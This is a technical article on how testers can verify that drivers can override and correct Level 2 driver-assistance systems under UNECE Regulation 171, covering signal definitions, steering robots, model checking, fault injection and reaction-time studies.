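The first step is to define the signals. Let h be the driver's force on the rim of the steering wheel. Cars usually measure torque in the steering column, so the tester divides that torque by the wheel's radius to get h. For a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, a force of 50 N, roughly enough to hold up a 5 kg bag, corresponds to a torque of 9.5 newton metres (N·m). Let y be true whenever the system has given way to the driver.

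Testers need access to the car's internal data to establish when y becomes true. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, France proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers tell testers how to identify the start of any system intervention, using flags or event codes on the vehicle's network, and correct for the delay if the only sign is on a screen. An override test needs the same information about when an intervention ends.

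The threshold comes from the clause. Since the force necessary must not exceed 50 N, any push of at least 50 N has to be enough:

h ≥ 50

A pothole can jolt the wheel past 50 N for a few milliseconds, so the tester also needs a minimum duration. If that duration is 0.1 seconds, held_0.1(h ≥ 50) means "the force has been at least 50 N throughout the last 0.1 seconds".

The response time needs a justification, and the distance the car drifts while the motor still opposes the driver can supply one. If the car starts out running straight and the system keeps accelerating it sideways at 3 m/s² for T seconds, it drifts ½ × 3 × T² metres. That is 1.5 metres in one second, 37.5 cm in half a second and about 9 cm in a quarter of a second. A tester who will accept 10 cm gets a limit of about 0.26 seconds, or 0.25 after rounding down. The minimum duration uses up 0.1 seconds of this, which leaves 0.15:

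always( held_0.1(h ≥ 50) → within_0.15(y) )

In words, whenever the driver has pushed hard enough for 0.1 seconds, the system gives way within the next 0.15 seconds. The 10 cm is still a choice, and a car already moving sideways would drift further. But now that the assumption is stated, another engineer can dispute it.

The formula has a flaw that is easy to miss in prose. A system that gave way for only a hundredth of a second in every tenth, and fought the driver the rest of the time, would satisfy it. The regulation gives the driver priority throughout "the overriding period", so a better version is

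always( held_0.25(h ≥ 50) → y )

The corrected formula requires the system to be giving way at every moment when the driver has been pushing with at least 50 N for the last quarter of a second. Unlike the earlier formula, it does not require a response when a driver shoves the wheel for 0.2 seconds and lets go, so a tester who cares about short shoves has to check both.

A run passes if the formula holds at every moment of the recording, and the car passes if every run passes. A learned policy may behave differently when the tester repeats a run. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed supplement to the 01 series that would clarify how repeatability applies to algorithms not based on rules. An override outside the network should give the same result each time, so variation between runs is a reason to check whether the override somehow depends on the policy.

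### One recording, two verdicts

The formula still doesn't define "giving way", and paragraph 5.5.3.4 supports two readings. The driver's steering input must override any feature that assists with steering, which suggests that the motor should stop opposing the driver. On this torque reading, y is true when the opposing torque is below, say, 0.5 N·m. But the system may also remain active as long as the driver has priority, which suggests that the driver only has to be able to turn the wheel, even if the motor resists. On this movement reading, y is true when the wheel has turned in the direction the driver is steering.

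In an invented recording from the approach to the roadworks, the driver pushes left with 55 N for one second. The wheel begins to turn left after 0.12 seconds, and the car follows, but the motor pushes right with 2 N·m throughout. At 0.25 seconds after the push begins, the car passes on the movement reading and fails on the torque reading.

The permission to remain active and an older test procedure both seem to favour the movement reading. In that procedure, reproduced in Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses*, the driver pushes until the car leaves its lane while the tester records the force. But the movement reading is too weak as it stands, because a wheel that turned by one degree would satisfy it.

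A better pass condition requires the driver's push to turn the wheel at least, for example, 90% as far with the system on as the same push does with it off. In the recording, the driver supplies 55 N × 0.19 m = 10.45 N·m and the motor cancels 2 N·m, leaving 81%. If the wheel angle rises in proportion to the torque, the car fails again. The tester also has to justify the 90% threshold.

The tester should report a margin along with the verdict. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, explains that temporal logic can be used to measure how robustly a system complies as well as to flag violations. On the torque reading, this car exceeds the limit by 1.5 N·m. The margin shows that the dispute is about heavy steering, not a wheel that the driver couldn't turn.

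### Research on translating traffic rules

Researchers have met the same problems with traffic law in general. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined". It translates a set of rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic and evaluates them on a public dataset. That logic can express the order of events but not deadlines in seconds. The steering clause includes a deadline, so it needs something like metric temporal logic, which can express one. Other researchers have used metric temporal logic for German motorway rules on keeping a safe distance and overtaking.

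Checking a formula against recorded traffic is useful, but it cannot settle what the law means. If many human drivers violate the formula for a safe distance, we cannot tell from the recording whether the formula is too strict or the drivers are following too closely.

Exceptions also make it harder to turn the duty into testable requirements. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a method that breaks road rules down into true-or-false statements, and find that it works only for simple laws such as those on traffic lights, seat belts and speed limits. Defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations that other rules can defeat, handles exceptions better. Under one such exception in Regulation 171, the system may allow the driver to make "minor lateral corrections", such as steering round a pothole, but UNECE does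 not define how large a correction can be before it counts as a full override.

Translating rules by hand is slow and needs experts in logic. Because these experts are scarce, it is also expensive to build the large sets of examples needed to train a dedicated translator. *TR2MTL* (2024) therefore uses a pre-trained language model to turn traffic rules into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) works in four stages and produces rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. These methods may save much labour where the law is complete. The steering clause contains no response time, so any figure in a model's output would be an assumption that the tester would have to justify, as with the quarter of a second above.

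## Testing the override mechanism

Testers can now measure the steering override against limits of 50 N of force at the steering wheel rim and a quarter of a second for the system to give way. How much the results prove depends on how the driver's input reaches the steering motor, because designs differ in whether the neural network can influence the override.

### From the driver's hands to the motor

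In most cars, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and an electric motor helps turn it. When the driver turns the steering wheel, a thin bar in the shaft twists slightly, and a sensor converts the twist into a torque reading. In manual driving, the steering controller multiplies that reading to set the motor's torque.

With driver assistance on, the controller also receives steering requests from the computer running the policy. Priority logic compares the driver's torque with a threshold and selects which input the motor follows. Because the motor can usually overpower the driver, steering units cap the torque that assistance software may request. The cap usually depends on speed.

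Each stage between the driver's push and the motor's release adds delay. Suppose the sensor's filter takes 20 milliseconds, waiting for the next message takes 10, checking that the push wasn't a pothole takes 100, and releasing the motor takes 30. The system then yields after 160 milliseconds. If a car takes 300 milliseconds, timestamps at each stage show where the extra delay occurred.

### Three places for the driver's input

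An override is easiest to verify when the system handles the driver's input outside the neural network. openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai, does this for the brake. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, a separate controller passes commands to the car only while the variable "controls_allowed" is true. Turning on cruise control makes it true, and pressing the brake must immediately make it false. The company concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network.

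A tester who confirms this by reading and testing the controller's code can conclude that the brake override works on every road, but not that the steering override does. openpilot's *Safety* page requires that the driver can retake control with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and doesn't list steering. For steering, the software relies partly on protections in the car's own steering unit, so the tester has to examine that unit too.

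In a blended design, the driver and the policy both apply torque, and the wheel follows the sum. If the driver pushes left with 9.5 N·m and the policy can push right with at most 3 N·m, the net torque is at least 6.5 N·m to the left, whatever the cameras record. If the policy can push with 12 N·m, the wheel may turn right despite the driver. The tester can therefore conclude that the driver can override the policy in every scene only if something outside the network limits the policy's torque.

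Drivers may still find blending pleasant. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment that compared manual steering, haptic shared control (the blended design) and traded control, in which control passes between driver and automation. Participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. They had no pedals, so the comparison covers only steering. A high rating would not show that a driver could overpower the motor.

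NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that, unlike the competing systems tested, Tesla's Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, then switched off its steering function completely when they adjusted the wheel. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

A designer can also feed the driver's torque to the network along with the camera frames. The policy might then learn that a light push to the left means "give those cones more room". However, the override then works only if the network responds correctly to every combination of push and scene. Unless there is also an override outside the network, the tester can report only how often the car yielded in the scenes tested.

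Some recent research deliberately puts software between the driver and the car. Oh, Lidard and colleagues developed the Human-Centered Safety Filter for motorsport in 2025. Princeton University describes it as filtering the driver's inputs in real time while leaving the driver free to push the limits. That may suit a racing circuit, but in a car whose driver must have priority, the tester would need evidence that such a filter never weakens an override.

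### Measuring force and delay

With the manufacturer's help, the tester can check the override without waiting for the policy to make a dangerous mistake. They disconnect the policy and send the priority logic an artificial command, such as the hardest right turn it accepts, while turning the wheel left. If the driver's input overrides that command, it should also override weaker ones. This test doesn't work if the policy itself processes the driver's torque, because disconnecting the policy also removes the override.

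A steering robot, a motor clamped to the wheel, applies force more consistently than a person. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments to Regulation 79 let testers measure the force on the wheel with either the car's own sensor or an external device such as a robot, and require at least 100 readings a second. One reading every 10 milliseconds is frequent enough to check a limit of 250 milliseconds.

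Most instruments record torque, so the force the driver must apply at the rim has to be calculated from the wheel's radius. Overriding a system that yields at 9.5 N·m takes 50 N on a rim with a radius of 0.19 m, but 56 N on one with a radius of 0.17 m. With a limit of 50 N, a car could therefore pass with its standard wheel and fail with a smaller optional one.

The car's own sensor also reads low when the wheel is speeding up, because part of the driver's effort goes into accelerating the wheel. If the wheel has a moment of inertia of 0.04 kg·m² and accelerates at 50 rad/s², the sensor reads 2 N·m too low, equivalent to about 10.5 N at the rim. The true force could then be above the limit when the reading is equivalent to 45 N. A robot that measures torque at the wheel avoids this error.

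The robot first applies a steadily rising force. The force recorded when the system gives way is higher than the real threshold, because the robot keeps pushing harder while the system reacts. If F₀ is the threshold, k the rate at which the force rises and τ the delay, the recorded force is

F = F₀ + k × τ

A tester can separate the threshold from the delay with runs at two different rates. Suppose the system releases control at 32 N when the force rises by 10 N per second, and at 50 N when it rises by 100 N per second. The delay is then (50 − 32) / (100 − 10) = 0.2 seconds, and the threshold is 30 N. In a run at 50 N per second, the system should release control at 40 N. If it does so at 46 N, the threshold or the delay is not constant, and the tester needs to run more rates. The robot then applies 50 N in one step and holds it, and the tester compares the delay in that run with the quarter-second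 limit.

The Regulation 79 test measures override force on a curved track at constant speed and lets the manufacturer cover other conditions with documents. A system that also changes lanes and turns at junctions needs more runs, with steering force applied in both directions. In a bend, the tyres tend to straighten the wheels, which helps a driver steering outwards. A driver steering further inwards has to overcome this tendency as well as any opposition from the system. Testing five speeds, four manoeuvres, two directions and three rates of force increase, with three runs of each combination, takes 360 runs, or 12 hours at two minutes a run.

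The 50 N limit rests partly on a bench study by OICA and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers. All participants agreed the force was easy to handle. This is good evidence that people can push that hard, but people on a test bench know they will have to push. A surprised driver with one hand on the wheel may take longer to reach 50 N, and the robot cannot measure that delay.

### The brake and accelerator

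In the brake test, the system slows the car at a steady 2 m/s² while a pedal robot brakes progressively harder. The system should stop controlling speed once the driver's braking exceeds its own. The robot then releases the pedal with an empty road ahead and the set speed well above the car's speed, so the system would accelerate if it were still in control. Under the original text of Regulation 171, the car fails if the system resumes speed control without a separate action by the driver.

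After an accelerator override, speed control should resume. Tesla's *Autopilot Features* likewise describes the accelerator as temporarily overriding the set speed and the brake as cancelling cruise control. In the standard openpilot settings described in comma.ai's post, pressing either pedal cancels it. That is more cautious, but it would not meet the requirement that speed control resume after an accelerator override.

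Drivers also use the pedals in awkward orders, such as braking before fully releasing the accelerator. Five on-off inputs have 32 possible combinations at each step and more than a billion possible sequences over six steps, which is too many for track tests to cover.

### Model checking the mode logic

In model checking, a computer explores every state a model can reach. It either confirms that a stated property always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. The method suits priority logic because, unlike a neural network, the logic has few states.

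The small design below is invented for illustration and covers only speed control. "Stand-by" means the system is on but not controlling anything. The driver uses the button to switch the system on and to resume assistance.

| Current mode | Event | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver presses the button | Stand-by |
| Stand-by | System is within its boundaries and the pedals are free | Active |
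| Active | System leaves its boundaries | Stand-by |
| Active | Driver brakes or accelerates harder than the system | Overridden |
| Overridden | Driver releases the pedals | Active |
| Any | Driver switches the system off | Off |

The property to check is that speed control does not resume after braking until the driver presses the button:

always( brake → next( not active unless button ) )

Here "brake" means the driver is braking harder than the system, and "next" means from the following step onwards. "Not active unless button" means the system stays out of active mode until the driver presses the button, or permanently if they never do.

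The checker soon finds a counterexample. The driver brakes while the system is active, and the mode changes to overridden. When the driver releases the brake, the mode returns to active even though nobody pressed the button. The designer used one rule for both pedals, but the regulation treats them differently.

Sending the system to stand-by when the driver brakes is an obvious repair, but it is not enough. The checker finds another counterexample in which the driver brakes, the system goes to stand-by, and it becomes active again as soon as the driver releases the pedal because it detects that it is within its boundaries. A tester who tried the repaired car just outside those boundaries, such as on a road with worn markings, would see it stay in stand-by and might pass it.

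A better repair adds a flag called "hold". Braking in any mode sets the flag, and only pressing the button with the brake released clears it. The system cannot be active while the flag is set. The model now has eight states (four modes, with the flag set or clear) and 32 input combinations, so the checker has at most 256 cases to examine. The property holds in all of them, including those where the driver brakes during an accelerator override. The flag can also enforce another clause of Regulation 171, under which speed control may not resume without driver input after emergency braking has stopped the car.

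A system that never became active would also satisfy the property, so the tester should check that the button can restore assistance and that speed control resumes after an accelerator override without braking.

Real control logic contains similar mistakes. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes Alice, an autonomous vehicle built at the California Institute of Technology, which had five modes. Its control software had to meet requirements such as preventing an ordinary "run" command from restarting a disabled vehicle. Model checking showed that an early version of the software did not meet its requirements.

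openpilot's mode logic includes an "overriding" state, which appears in a unit test reproduced by Qodo, and separate override events for steering and speed. Unit tests of this kind check the sequences their programmer wrote down, whereas a model checker also tries the others.

The method can handle much larger designs. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) checked a 746-line model with more than 2 million states and 2 billion transitions. But each added component multiplies the number of states, so engineers often have to restrict the search. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) checked the logic that decides which component controls the car, but considered only combinations of failures within the scope of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. That paper and *Experiences from Large-Scale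 Model Checking* (2020) both limited the number of steps searched. A search limited to 20 steps can miss a fault that takes 21 steps to reach, so the tester should ask for the limits along with the result.

### Injecting faults

The proof covers the model, which may differ from the car. The model assumes that messages arrive on time, that the motor stops pushing when the logic commands it to, and that "brake" is true exactly when the driver brakes harder than the system. The proof also assumes that the car's software matches the model and that nothing else can command the motor. Fault injection tests what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

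Regulation 171 requires the system to detect failures that affect its safe operation, inform the driver, and end the affected assistance safely, gradually if possible. Regulation 79 lets the approval authority simulate faults inside a unit by sending false signals to the rest of the car. A tester can simulate faults in the override the same way.

| Injected fault | Acceptable response | Sign of failure in the log |
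|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor stuck at zero | Warning, then assistance fades out | The robot pushes with 50 N, the sensor reads zero and the motor keeps opposing it |
| Torque sensor stuck at a high value | Warning that the sensor has failed | The system records an override with nobody touching the wheel, and steering stops without a warning |
| Brake signal missing | Speed control ends | Brake pressure rises while speed control stays active |
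| Steering messages stop for 100 milliseconds | Motor torque fades out | The motor keeps following the last command |
| Speed signal reads 5 km/h on a motorway | Steering unit rejects the value | The torque cap rises to the level for parking |

The false speed signal may be the most dangerous of these faults. Some steering units allow much more torque at parking speeds, so if the signal falsely reports a low speed at 110 km/h, the car could turn the wheel harder than the driver can resist. Testers should inject this fault on a bench before doing so on a closed track.

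The tester should inject each fault before, during and after a push on the steering wheel, and should also restart the driving computer while the "hold" flag is set. If the restart clears the flag, the car can resume speed control after braking, even though the model checker found no fault in the logic.

### The seconds after an override

Even an override that works can lead to a crash. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use, and classified 111 of them as "inadvertent steering override". In the 55 of these that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to or realising it, while cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55, the crash happened less than five seconds after the override.

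comma.ai's post advises developers that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". That is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, which is the first principle of the company's safety model. In NHTSA's cases, though, the steering did nothing and the cars left their lanes, because the drivers were not paying attention.

The competing systems in NHTSA's comparison suspended lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. The automatic resumption probably protects a driver who knocks the wheel with a knee. But a driver who steers away from traffic cones on purpose doesn't want the car to steer back, and it is hard to predict whether a learned policy will do that.

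The scenarios that UNECE prescribes for assessing the system's behaviour exclude corrective steering by the driver, so the tester has to add runs in which the robot moves the car sideways and lets go of the wheel. The log should include the driver's torque, the motor's torque, the mode, the car's position and the policy's planned path, even while the priority logic isn't using it.

Suppose the policy plans to pass 30 cm from the cones, and the driver moves the car out to 90 cm. The policy may treat the new position as an error and plan an increasingly sharp turn back. In the log, the planned steering then opposes the driver's torque and grows as the driver keeps pushing. If the override lies outside the network, the driver may feel nothing until they let go and the policy's steering request reaches the motor. In ordinary lane keeping, Regulation 171 doesn't allow the system to change sideways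 acceleration by more than 2.5 m/s² in half a second, and the tester can apply that limit from the moment of release.

The car may also return smoothly to the path the driver has just rejected. A policy with no record of the override receives nearly the same images as before and is likely to produce nearly the same plan. Suppose the driver moves the car from 30 cm to 90 cm away from the cones, and three seconds after release it is 35 cm away. It has then undone 55 of the 60 cm, or 92% of the correction. The same return to the lane's centre is desirable after a driver steers round a pothole, so the tester has to judge it by whether the hazard is still there.

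An override can also leave the car in a position that doesn't appear in the training data, such as straddling a lane line at an angle. After release, the planned path may then jump from one frame to the next, or the steering may swing from side to side. To check for this, the tester can have the robot release the wheel at every combination of five sideways positions, three angles and three speeds (45 in total), and compare the logs with those from releases in the middle of the lane.

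The robot's corrections should be imperfect, like a human driver's. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers in the first seconds after taking over as misjudging distances, reacting strongly to fast-approaching objects and acting after a delay. In a study with 41 participants, a version of the model that adjusted to each driver's recent actions gave earlier warning of hazardous takeovers than versions that did not.

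Sun and colleagues want the car to detect and correct unsafe inputs. Changing a driver's override would conflict with the driver's priority under Regulation 171. A tester can instead use the same kind of model to program the robot to steer late, turn too far and then steer back. The policy then has to resume from positions in which real drivers are likely to leave the car.

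## Testing whether the driver can correct an error in time

A steering robot starts pushing at the moment its program specifies, but a driver first has to notice that the car is off course, decide what to do and move their hands. The car keeps drifting in the meantime, so the driver can be too late to correct the error even when the override works.

### What the regulations require

Paragraph 5.3.6 of Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that its control actions "remain controllable for the driver", including any that result from a failure, from reaching a system boundary or from switching the system off. The design must account for the driver's potential reaction time in the situation, so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment, even halfway through a lane change.

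UNECE lists five strategies a manufacturer may use. The system can limit its steering output, adjust the car's position in the lane, account for the type of road, account for what other road users are doing, or monitor the driver. The manufacturer may add others, but must describe its design in detail to the approval authority. A separate clause requires the system to adapt its speed before and during a manoeuvre when necessary to keep the manoeuvre controllable.

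None of these clauses gives a reaction time in seconds for the person supervising the system. Oddly, UNECE does give one for the driver of another car. Before a lane change, the gap to a faster car approaching in the target lane must be long enough for that car's driver, who is assumed to react in 1.4 seconds and brake at 3 m/s². Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, set out the formula, in which v is the speed of the car changing lanes:

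gap = (v_rear − v) × 1.4 + (v_rear − v)² / (2 × 3) + v × 1

If the assisted car is travelling at 25 m/s and the other car at 35 m/s, the gap must be about 56 metres. The tester has to choose and justify a reaction time for the assisted car's own driver.

Drivers of Level 3 cars get much longer to take over than drivers of Level 2 cars. Under Regulation 157, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after an unanswered takeover request before it begins stopping the car by itself, except after a severe failure. A Level 2 driver may get no request, because the system may not detect its own error.

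The wording on controllability is also about to change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the 02 series as including controllability requirements for complex scenarios.

### How long the car takes to leave its lane

The time available depends mainly on how much room the car has and how sharply it swerves. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use a simulated lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors. When the car is centred, the room on each side is

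(3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m

Now suppose the policy steers towards the cones by mistake. The car's sideways acceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ (that is, by 5 m/s² every second) until it reaches 3 m/s², which takes 0.6 seconds. By then the car is moving sideways at 0.9 m/s and has drifted 0.18 metres. It covers the remaining 0.488 metres in a time t given by

0.9t + ½ × 3 × t² = 0.488

so t is about 0.34 seconds, and the car reaches the line about 0.94 seconds after the error begins. A common estimate of how long a surprised driver takes to react is 1.5 seconds. By that time the car would be about 1.5 metres over the line.

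To leave the driver 1.5 seconds, a constant error would have to stay below 2 × 0.668 / 1.5², or about 0.6 m/s². Even that leaves no time for the correction itself, because the car arrives at the line still moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. If the driver can then accelerate the car back towards the middle of the lane at 2 m/s², an error *a* is correctable only if

½ × a × 1.5² × (1 + a/2) ≤ 0.668

which lowers the limit to about 0.48 m/s². The limit falls quickly for slower drivers and narrower lanes. The table leaves nothing over for the correction.

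| Reaction time | Largest constant error, 3.5 m lane | Largest constant error, 3 m lane at roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.34 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 0.59 m/s² | 0.37 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0.33 m/s² | 0.21 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 0.21 m/s² | 0.13 m/s² |

The example borrows an acceleration limit of 3 m/s² and a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ from Regulation 171 as illustrative caps. The acceleration limit restricts what a manufacturer may specify for lane keeping, so it does not cap errors. The jerk limit applies to the average over half a second, so the acceleration could jump to 2.5 m/s² at once and to 3 m/s² half a second later. The car would then reach the line in 0.72 seconds, though a fault could exceed both limits.

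The calculation also assumes a straight, level road and a car that starts parallel to the lane and slides sideways without turning. A real car turns as it swerves, so a front corner reaches the line sooner. But the tyres are further in than the mirrors and reach it later, and the car takes a moment to respond to a steering command.

If the manufacturer states its limit as a steering angle, the effect of that limit depends on speed. In the simplified vehicle model that Ghalan and colleagues use, sideways acceleration is the square of the speed times the angle of the front wheels, divided by the wheelbase. For their car, an error of 0.59 m/s² corresponds to a front-wheel angle of 1.3 degrees at 32 km/h but only 0.11 degrees at 110 km/h.

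Limiting the steering output, the first strategy on UNECE's list, solves only part of the problem. A bend with a radius of 600 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 1.56 m/s² at 110 km/h, so a car capped at 0.5 m/s² could not follow it. If the cap is high enough for the bend, the policy can still issue no steering command. The car then leaves its lane about 0.93 seconds after the bend begins, nearly as soon as in the sharp swerve. Slowing to 70 km/h before the bend would give the driver 1.46 seconds. An alert driver may also see the bend coming and have their hands ready.

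### Lane changes

If the car crosses a lane line during ordinary lane keeping, a driver who sees it knows that something is wrong. The car is supposed to cross the line in a lane change, so the driver has to use the mirrors and the surrounding traffic to judge whether it is making an error.

Mattas and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and Vanderbilt University, measured 692 manual and assisted lane changes on a motorway near Nashville in 2024. The Level 2 systems in five of their six cars could change lanes there. Four of these systems moved the car sideways more gently than human drivers did, but the fifth completed the lane change in about five seconds. If that car started in the centre of its lane and its sideways speed rose and fell like half a sine wave, its side would reach the line about 1.4 seconds after it began to move sideways. A driver who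 waited until the car began this movement to look in the mirror would probably be too late to keep it in its lane.

The safety drivers never expressed concern about these quick lane changes, which is some evidence that they were comfortable, but the experiment didn't require them to correct a mistake. Three of the cars changed lanes in front of another instrumented car, and all three made its driver slow down. One of those lane changes was rated as a hard challenge for the car behind. The American cars did not have to meet UN rules, and their designs did not follow them.

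According to GlobalAutoRegs, the JRC has also studied "vehicle controllability and driver reactiveness" and presented the results in July 2025 to the group drafting Regulation 171.

### How long drivers take after a request

Most takeover research concerns requests from Level 3 systems. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that applies to all situations. They define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel.

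One analysis in the review covered 520 takeover cases from the literature and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, though the first experiment found no significant effect of age.

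Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers need, and those drivers matter most to a tester. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than the average. A car that allows only the average time therefore gives many drivers too little time to take over.

These figures do not transfer directly to Level 2. A Level 3 driver may have been watching a film, so a Level 2 driver who is watching the road should react faster. But a Level 3 driver learns from the takeover request that something is wrong and when to act. Without a request, the driver has to work out both from the car's movement, which takes longer.

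### Errors that come without a warning

Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, tested such silent errors for BMW with 20 drivers in Phoenix, Arizona. Eight regularly used Level 2 systems and 12 had never done so. Each drove hands-free on a motorway at around 65 to 70 mph, with a trained safety driver in the passenger seat. The safety driver had extra pedals and secretly made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, first with an urgent warning and then with no warning.

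Video was available for 18 drivers. They began to steer between 417 and 1,435 milliseconds after the car started moving sideways, and were significantly faster with the warning than without it. Regular users were no faster than beginners. These drivers steered almost as soon as their hands reached the wheel, although the German carmakers' association VDA lists longer transition times among its concerns about hands-free driving.

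The range matters more than it may appear to. In the worked example, the car would have drifted 6 centimetres when the fastest driver started to steer. When the slowest started, it would have been 1.3 metres over the line. (BMW's drifts were different, so this is a comparison of reaction times only.)

Witt and colleagues conclude that an attentive driver can control both kinds of drift. Their results support this for the drifts they used, but the conditions were favourable. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle or debris was in the way. Every driver also experienced the drift with a warning first, so by the second they knew the car could suddenly leave its lane. A driver who had never seen this happen might have taken longer.

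Some participants believed the system was responsible for the driving, or that it would always warn them in time, but they still grabbed the wheel quickly. A wrong belief about responsibility may do more harm after months of uneventful driving than in a test with 10-minute sections and a stranger in the passenger seat.

### What happens after the first reaction

Drivers can react quickly but badly. Several of BMW's drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel before they recovered, and some steered so strongly that the safety driver had to help stabilise the car, though none crashed or lost control. Liang and colleagues find a related pattern in the wider literature, where drivers with very little time to take over tend to respond quickly but control the car poorly, partly because they overreact.

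Sun and colleagues likewise note that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well someone then controls the car. One reason, according to Feng (2026) in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, is that looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different rates, so the first movement of the wheel is an incomplete measure of readiness.

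The largest body of evidence on what follows an intervention comes from ordinary driving. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds from carmakers' own systems and the rest from openpilot. After removing takeovers for turns, lane changes, red lights and similar reasons, they analysed 6,206. In 65.6% of those involving braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

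They then looked at time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In about a quarter, the car was still closing after five seconds and had not regained its earlier margin.

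Time-to-collision can fall after the takeover even when the driver corrects the error successfully, so a tester should also measure the smallest gap and the braking. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 10 m/s, which gives a time-to-collision of 3 seconds. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² relative to the vehicle in front, the time-to-collision first falls to about 2.2 seconds because the gap is still shrinking, but the car stops closing with 5 metres left.

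Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and classified 323 as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30% of them, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared late or did not match them. The drivers may have been reacting to something the system had not properly registered, although the recordings do not show the cause.

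### Running the test

The tester first chooses an error and injects it as a false steering request after the policy's output, much as BMW's safety driver triggered the drifts with a switch. The calculation above suggests a starting size of perhaps 0.3 m/s² for a 3.5-metre lane, which the tester can raise in steps towards 0.6 m/s² and beyond if the drivers cope.

The set should also include errors of omission, such as holding the wheel straight as a bend begins or failing to brake for a queue. It should include at least one error in the middle of a lane change. The tester should run the larger errors on a closed track with soft cones.

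A test showing that drivers can correct errors of up to 0.5 m/s² applies to the policy only if a separate limiter or a computed bound rules out larger errors.

The drivers should be ordinary licence holders who vary in age and in experience of driver assistance. They should not know when an error will come or what kind it will be. Each driver can be fully surprised only once, so the response to the first error is the main result, and the tester should report responses to later errors separately. Ten minutes of uneventful driving before the first error is rather short for a system that people may supervise for hours.

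Half of the drivers should get a warning with their first error and half should not, which avoids the problem with the order of BMW's drifts. The runs without a warning are more important, because a policy that mistakes old paint for a lane line may give no sign of doubt. In those runs the tester also has to suppress indirect clues, such as a colour change on the dashboard.

The pass criterion needs to be settled before the first run. BMW's drifts show how much depends on it. By the authors' standard every driver controlled the car, but if the standard had been that no wheel may cross the line, several drivers would have failed. A reasonable criterion is that the tyres stay inside both lane lines and the safety driver does not intervene. It has to cover both lines because of drivers like the second of these two, who are invented:

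- The first reacts to an error of 0.5 m/s² after 1.2 seconds and steers back at 2 m/s². The car drifts 45 centimetres in total and stays in its lane, with 22 centimetres to spare.
- The second reacts after 0.9 seconds but wrenches the wheel, and the car crosses the opposite line.

The second driver reacts faster but fails. To tell such cases apart, the log should record when the error began, when the driver first steered, how far the car drifted, how far it overshot and when it settled.

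The tester must also decide how many drivers have to succeed. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, grades controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). Under its guidance, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm, and C2 means that at least 90% can. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that these classes assume an attentive driver. Testing against them also requires more people than most studies have. If one driver in 20 would fail, a sample of 18 would still have a 40% chance of including no driver who would fail.

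### Test drivers, simulators and driver models

Testing ordinary drivers is slow and somewhat dangerous, so manufacturers have good reason to look for substitutes, most obviously trained test drivers. But trained drivers expect errors and know how to handle the car. If one of them cannot correct an error even when expecting it, the tester can reject the design without testing anyone else, but a trained driver's success is little evidence that a tired commuter could do the same.

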